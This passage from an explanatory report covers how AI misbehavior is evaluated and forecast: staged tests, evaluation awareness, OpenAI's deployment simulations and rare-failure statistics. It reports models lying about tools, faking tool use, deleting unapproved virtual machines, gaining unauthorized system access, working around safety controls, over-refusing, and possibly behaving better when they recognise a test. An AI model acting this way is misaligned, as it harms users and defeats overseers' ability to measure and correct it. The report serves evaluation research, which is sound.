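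Staged tests still depend on how realistic they are. People with experience of AI rated a sample of the scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for realism on average, but a model may notice clues that people miss. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) staged work as a coding assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The four models they tested could not reliably tell the staged work from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of them.

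### Evaluation awareness

A staged test predicts a model's conduct only if the model acts as it would outside the test. It may act differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a system deletes inconvenient files in 10% of the tasks it takes for real work, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will see deletions in 2% of all tests. If a new version recognizes 95%, that figure will fall to 0.5%. The new version will look four times safer, although it behaves no better in real use.

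Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

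The institute has the same difficulty with its sabotage tests. Two later models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the tests. Counting how often models mention a test gives only a minimum for how often they recognize one, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The models Petrova and Burden tested averaged 4.83 out of 5 in scenarios on evaluation awareness, but a model that concealed its awareness could also score well.

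A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and has since added tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

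### Looking for suspicious patterns of answers

Evaluators can also look for signs of unusual behavior in a model's pattern of answers. Item response theory, a method from human testing, estimates the level of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its common two-parameter form:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's level, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 2, the chance is 88% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 12% for a model one unit below.

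Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Among the 134 models with complete data, three factors explained 77% of the variation:

- Refusal strictness is how readily a model refuses requests.
- Truthfulness is how accurately it answers, and was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm combines a benchmark of harmful requests with one about health.

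Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Refusing raises a model's score on several benchmarks, so a developer could raise its average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in these results, less than in Petrova and Burden's study, so whether safety looks like one trait or several depends partly on which tests researchers choose.

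The method can also detect crude cheating, because a model that passes hard questions but fails easy ones gives an improbable pattern of answers. To test this, the researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. Some models received this instruction for every question, and others only for their weakest area or after a trigger phrase. With a cut-off that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 80% to 100% of the cases where the instruction applied selectively. It caught only 35% of the runs where the instruction applied to every question, because the answers resembled those of a consistently stricter model. Comparing the results with the model's earlier level caught 84% of these runs.

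If one model in 100 cheated selectively and the check caught 90% of such cases, only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The researchers also used simple instructions, so their results don't show whether the check would catch a model trained to evade it.

### Consistent scores and later conduct

About ten well-chosen questions could estimate a model's full score on several of these benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that this does not show that the benchmarks predict safety in use. A standard formula shows why consistent measurement is not enough:

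observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the conduct measure)

Reliability means consistency, scored from 0 to 1. If the measures of the trait and of conduct each have a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between the trait and conduct is 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.4, which perfect reliability would raise to 0.5. If the true correlation is zero, the observed correlation will also be zero, however consistent the test is.

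Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose trying tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A test that misses these models is clearly inadequate. Catching them shows that a test can detect at least some dangerous tendencies, but deliberately created faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Researchers also can't learn the base rate from such an experiment, because they decide how many faulty models to include.

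Petrova and Burden suggest comparing their scores with incident reports and user complaints to test whether the scores predict how AI systems behave in use, but they leave this to future work.

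## Forecasts of AI misbehavior checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' misbehavior with what the models later did in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
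2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers fix the grader's instructions for each category of misbehavior and record how often the grader finds it. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the rates.

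Suppose a user asked an older model for a summary of research on sleep and then for its sources. The new model receives both requests and the older model's summary, and writes its own reply to the second request. If graders find invented facts in 100 of 100,000 such replies, the forecast is that the same proportion of the new model's replies in real use will contain them.

The forecast is mechanical, since nobody adjusts the rates by judgment. It is not strictly actuarial, because the researchers fit no formula to past outcomes. It is more like a job tryout, in which an employer watches an applicant do a sample of the actual work.

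### The test on GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and applied the method to the earlier models retrospectively.

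The study covered 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2.
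- The forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

Comparing the simulation with GPT-5.2's rates tests whether the simulation is worth running, much as comparing COMPAS with untrained readers tested whether COMPAS was worth using. A developer that monitors its current model already has rates like GPT-5.2's.

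The difficult prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so failure rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use. To forecast the rate in ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on difficult prompts to the logarithm of the rate in ordinary use. This estimate is actuarial, but each line is based on only three earlier models.

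They scored every forecast with a penalty that is lowest when the predicted rate p equals the observed rate q:

penalty = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

This rule penalizes the same proportional error much more for common misbehavior than for rare misbehavior. Over 100,000 replies, a forecast of half the observed rate adds about 1.9 to the total penalty if the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, and about 58 if it is 300 per 100,000.

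### Results for the three hypotheses

Williams and colleagues report the first two comparisons at three stages, because they changed the forecasts once and later corrected mistakes in the baselines. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower penalty. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were really better.

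| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on March 6 | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts updated on April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Baselines corrected after outcomes were known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. In the final analysis its average penalty was slightly worse.

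The forecasting method beat the difficult prompts, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.047 suggests. The researchers had seen the outcomes before they corrected the baseline, and they acknowledge that this makes the result not confirmatory. The forecasts from March were not significantly better than the difficult prompts. Three of the nine categories account for nearly all of the final advantage. In two of those, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts had become too easy to be informative. GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of them, so the fitted lines predicted failure rates close to zero in real use.

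The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior, which supports the third hypothesis. In 700,000 replies, a behavior at the 0.003% threshold would occur about 20 times, and almost certainly at least ten. But this conclusion assumes that the audit catches every behavior that occurs ten or more times. The evidence for that is one case, in which an audit of simulated conversations would have caught a new and fairly common behavior in GPT-5.1 before its release.

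### How close the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues published the rates for every category. The table shows six of them, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
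| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but that rate rose. Both categories are common, so they largely determined the result of the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, and without lying about tools it would have done much worse. Because the result depends so heavily on two categories, this test cannot show whether the method is better in general.

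According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. But in the published figures for GPT-5.4, simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5.

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the observed rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation.

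The simulation was more useful when behavior changed a lot. Williams and colleagues examined disallowed-content categories in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was correct for 84% of the large changes.

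Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts didn't predict a direction of change, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of nine of the ten large changes, and the difficult prompts seven. Only four of the original 13 large changes were for GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

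For GPT-5.4, the rates in 11 categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation came closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's rate did in eight of them. It came closer in three of the other nine categories. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast assumes no change, which is bound to be inaccurate where the change was large. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change. But developers most need to know about large increases, and a method that assumes no change can't predict them.

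### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also got the direction of change wrong, predicting a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 when the rate more than tripled.

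Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors. The conversations may have changed, because people use a new model differently. Or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions in which the model really works, such as its tools. To tell these apart, they ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ real rate)

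The first ratio on the right compares two simulations of the same model, so it shows the effect of the conversations. The second compares a simulation with real use on the same kind of conversations, so it shows how realistic the simulation is.

The largest errors came mainly from unrealistic simulation conditions. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the forecasts would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5, so poor realism must have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model on different software than ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. If new tests confirm the improvement, the error is less worrying for later forecasts.

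Conversations also change while a model is in use. In the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. A single rate for a model therefore averages over changing conditions, and Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations for forecasts.

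### How far the test can be trusted

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, so readers can see what changed later. They filed the first version on March 6, which they describe as before the release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5. The difference hardly matters, because they only measured outcomes from March 12 to 26. The April 20 update matters more because, although nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, GPT-5.4 had been in use for about six weeks, and informal knowledge of its behavior could have influenced the changes.

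The update was meant to make the simulation more realistic, but it made the forecast for harassment less accurate. The system card's estimate works out to about 47 per 100,000 replies, while the updated forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4.

The registration also helped expose a copying error. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They corrected the error even though the correction weakened their result.

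The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, which makes the two comparable but hides any mistake the graders make both times. If a grader misses 60% of deceptive replies both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is 2.5 times as high. When misbehavior is rare, many of the grader's flags may also be false alarms. Studies of violence that counted only arrests had a similar but less serious weakness, because the police did not also make the predictions.

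For most of the honesty categories, the graders also read the model's private reasoning. If a future model stops writing its intentions there, the forecast and measured rates of misbehavior will both fall, and the method will appear to work even if the graders are missing misbehavior.

Instruments for predicting violence have looked better in their designers' studies than in independent ones, and in this case the developer tested its own method on its own products. The researchers did publish unfavorable results, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

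The results also apply to only part of ChatGPT's use. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and software that other companies build on the models. People may ask for different things in a temporary chat, and companies may give the model more power to act. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

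Replaying real conversations has one clear advantage over staged tests, which is that GPT-5.2 had more trouble telling the simulated conversations from real use. When researchers asked it whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests.

### Later forecasts and coding agents

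A forecasting method needs repeated checks before people can trust it, and these have been hard to make because OpenAI keeps changing the simulation. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the new measurements were not comparable with the old ones, and it promises to make such checks a priority. Improving the simulation is sensible, but after each change, earlier results no longer show how accurate the current version is. Running the old and new versions side by side for one release would avoid this problem.

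For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, rather than with real rates, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel out. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a loose statistical threshold, at which about one in ten unchanged categories will appear to have changed.

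The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Given the miss with GPT-5.4, this result is only weak reassurance until someone compares it with real use.

Forecasting is harder for agents that edit files and run commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast, so Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the results of its commands. They gave the second model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and judged which run was real. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the second model lacked these aids and in 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

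With this method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions in its employees' coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one real case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use, it found increases similar in size to those in the simulation. This supports the method, but some of the replayed conversations came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on an older model's conversations.

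OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so if the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehavior that was harder to see. But Astra also respected security limits more often in other tests, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

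### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside assessors don't have a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. The team replayed 100,000 of the conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

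Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes them useful for spotting large differences between models, but too unreliable for choosing between similar ones.

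*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100 per 100,000. The WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though they predate the behavior.

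In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to AI agents' work, such as lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles a long task with tools.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes it hard to tell when the model has hidden its doubts. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

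Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the tool that stages conversations to provoke misbehavior, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because behavior in ordinary conversations indicates something about how models behave under pressure, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, gave nearly the same ranking but could share the bias.

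An outside assessor could therefore use public conversations to make rough forecasts about a chatbot and register them before its release. Checking the forecasts would still require the developer to measure and publish the real rates, or to let the assessor do so. OpenAI has compared such forecasts with real rates only for its own models, and the WildChat conversations came from users of earlier OpenAI models, so the error could be larger for another company's chatbot.

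## What safe conduct in tests can show when serious harm is rare

OpenAI's forecasting method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and the most serious harms may be much rarer than that. If so, evaluators have only a number of test runs in which nothing went wrong.

A short calculation shows how much such a record is worth. If a system fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent and representative of real use, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

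(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The table shows what different limits would allow if people then used the system 10 million times a day.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
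|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The system's real failure rate could be zero after three thousand clean runs, so the runs don't show that it will fail 10,000 times a day. But the tests alone can't rule out a rate just below the limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight widely used sets of safety tests. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result puts an upper limit of about 1 in 700 on the failure rate. These tests are useful for detecting common failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would show no failures on a set of 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails on 0.1% would show none 59% of the time.

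Evaluators often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the rest safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective number of runs = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is how closely results from the same template resemble one another, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates and ρ is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 880 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 290. Missed failures also raise the limit. If a grader catches only 40% of failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures give a limit of 1 in 400.

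### The problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. To see one failure, testers would wait over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

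Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no other information should expect after watching a program run for T hours without failing:

chance of another t hours without failure = T ÷ (T + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. We would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failure before we could expect an even chance of another billion.

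AI developers can test much faster than this because they can run thousands of copies at once. A large company could run thirty million short conversations. In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible for ordinary software too. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also argue that no single numerical limit applies to all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it.

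### Using other evidence

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone, and can also use a developer's record with earlier products as evidence. If n earlier products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe AI models, that is 6/7, so the sixth has about a 14% chance of being unsafe. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

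Experts can also draw on their knowledge of how a system works. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain important because safety claims are rarely certain. But even a small doubt can raise the expected failure rate far above the claimed limit. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10 million runs, but thinks that if this is wrong, the rate could be 1 in 1,000. The 1% doubt alone could add 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, which is a hundred times the claimed limit.

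A more demanding test can provide more evidence per run. Kaur gives the example of an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, evaluators would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds that much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 2,000. However, they can measure the attack's success rate against dangerous models only by trying it on models they already know to be dangerous.

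### Extrapolating from trends

Software engineers have long tried to predict rare failures from how failure rates fall as programmers fix bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could check whether the trend held that far.

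In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the ten riskiest prompts in a test to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt will be in a much larger set. They estimate each prompt's probability p of getting a harmful reply, because a prompt that gets a harmless reply on one try may get a harmful one in a thousand tries. They assume that −ln(p) for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest p is 0.03% among 100 prompts and 0.25% among 1,000, the forecast is about 1.2% for 10,000 prompts and 3.8% for 100,000.

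Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the real value. Their method improves on the rule of three because it extracts information from tests in which nothing went wrong. But they only checked forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test, and they assumed that the prompts in use would be of the same kind as those in the test.

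Estimating such small probabilities usually takes many replies per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer. It samples replies from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then divides each reply's weight by how much more likely the alteration made that reply. If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure.

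Their results also show that a model can do well on a test and still give harmful replies when questions are repeated or reworded. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times. For one question, the worst of 25 rewordings raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents on long tasks.

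### Many conversations, few models

Researchers built FoVOx, the Swedish instrument for predicting violent crime, from records on 2,248 patients. Each patient was a separate case, and some committed a violent crime while others did not, so the researchers could see which facts distinguished the two groups. A developer with millions of conversations from one AI model has a great deal of evidence about that model but only one case for learning which test results distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

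The correction for prompts from the same template can also be applied to conversations with the same model. If ρ is 0.1 for these conversations, a million of them provide about as much information about models in general as one conversation with each of ten unrelated models. Another million would add almost nothing.

Few frontier models are available as cases. If ten models pass a test and none causes a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the share of passing models that will cause one is still 26%. (The rule of three, an approximation that is less accurate for small samples, gives 30%.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 models with no disasters. These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but successive models from one company often share data and training methods.

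### When copies fail together

After release, a model may run as thousands of nearly identical copies. Suppose 10,000 copies each do one job a day, with an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each day. But they might all share a hidden fault, and something they all read, such as a false news report, might trigger it on one day in a thousand. All 10,000 would then fail on that day and none on the others.

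If the copies fail independently, testing 3,000 of them on a single day would probably reveal a failure, since a clean result would be only 5% likely. If they share the fault, a clean result would be 99.9% likely. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared fault evaluators would need to test on about 3,000 different days to put the same limit on that rate.

Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each received a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those programs did, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on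 Hugging Face.

Shared faults also weaken attempts to have copies check one another. Suppose three programs decide by majority vote, and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a million. If they always make the same errors, the vote will be wrong once in 1,000 cases, as often as a single program.

Success on the steps of a long task can have a common cause too. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, evaluators sometimes test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows why a low average success rate on each step can be misleading. An agent that succeeds at each of two steps 1% of the time will complete both on 1 in 10,000 first tries if the steps are independent, but on 1 in 100 if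 a hidden condition makes them succeed or fail together.

The number of attempts also matters. In another example, an agent has failed all ten tests of each of a task's four steps. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%, provided it attempts no more than 169 steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for no more than ten attempted steps.

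### When tests stop representing use

All these calculations assume that the tested system is the one people will use. An update can break this assumption even when it is meant to fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, so engineers need a long run without failures to regain their confidence. If an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that affects 1% of runs, it adds an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 30 million clean runs of the old version would not reduce it.

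New tools can put a system in situations that no test covered. Suppose a company adds a payment tool after 3,000 clean runs, and 2% of real jobs use it. The clean runs are still evidence that the failure rate for the other jobs is at most 0.1%, but they provide no upper limit for jobs that use the payment tool. If all of those failed, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 2.1%.

The assumption fails if a system deliberately conceals its behavior, and more testing of the same kind can't fix that. If a model misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, 30 million test runs will show no misbehavior, just as 3,000 would. Kaur argues that when one strategy governs a model's conduct in every test it recognizes, all the runs together can reveal no more than that strategy does. People conceal their intentions too, but instruments such as the VRAG rely heavily on what a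 person did before the assessment, which good behavior in an interview can't change.

### What assessors of violent extremism do

Terrorist attacks are so rare that people who assess the risk of violent extremism also have very few outcomes to learn from. For *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues searched for every study up to the end of 2021 that tested a tool for assessing this risk. They found 20 eligible studies of six tools, with 1,106 participants in total. No study assessed people first and then followed them to see who became violent.

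The researchers in these studies instead scored people whose outcomes they already knew, often from news reports and other public sources. Scores on one tool, the TRAP-18, had an average correlation of .62 with the outcomes, though results varied widely. This correlation is high, but it may be inflated, because journalists look harder for warning signs in someone who has carried out an attack, and a rater who knows about the attack may see more of them. Raters usually agreed well in research, but in one of the two studies of everyday practice their agreement was much lower on some measures.

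Five of the six tools use structured professional judgment. Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOCOL*, their plan for the review, explain that the field has largely set actuarial methods aside because researchers had too few repeat offenses to work with and had mostly studied attackers without comparing them with similar people who never attacked anyone. Some practitioner teams have created their own scales or relied on unaided judgment. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues consider the tools useful as checklists of what to investigate and treat, but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone.

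This is a sensible use of untested tools, but experts also need feedback on outcomes, and these assessors get very little. Studying outcomes that occur more often can help a little. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues in which similar factors predicted both extremist attitudes and extremist violence. But many people with extreme views never become violent, so a factor that predicts the views well may still poorly identify the few who will attack.

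## What AI assessments and certification laws rest on today

Like the people who assess violent extremists, AI developers have very few disasters to learn from but must still decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. They publish much of their evidence in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, about 50 of them on alignment, or how the model tends to behave.

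The table sorts some of the main alignment findings in the card's summary by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Kind of evidence | Finding for Mythos 5.1 | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it | Anthropic's own rating of the severity, "low" |
| Graded tests | In an automated audit, it misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 and less than Claude Mythos 5 | Earlier models |
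| Counts from use inside Anthropic | It worked around safety controls in under 0.01% of monitored outputs | None stated |
| Stated predictions | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | The earlier rating, "very low" |

The summary gives no threshold, set in advance, at which any of these would have stopped the release. Comparing each model with earlier ones can hide a gradual decline. If five successive models each misbehaved 10% more often than the one before, the fifth would misbehave about 60% more often than the model that preceded the first.

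A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs. Anthropic adds that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. This explanation is more reassuring than the low rate, but it is a judgment about motive that the count alone can't support.

### Risk ratings in words

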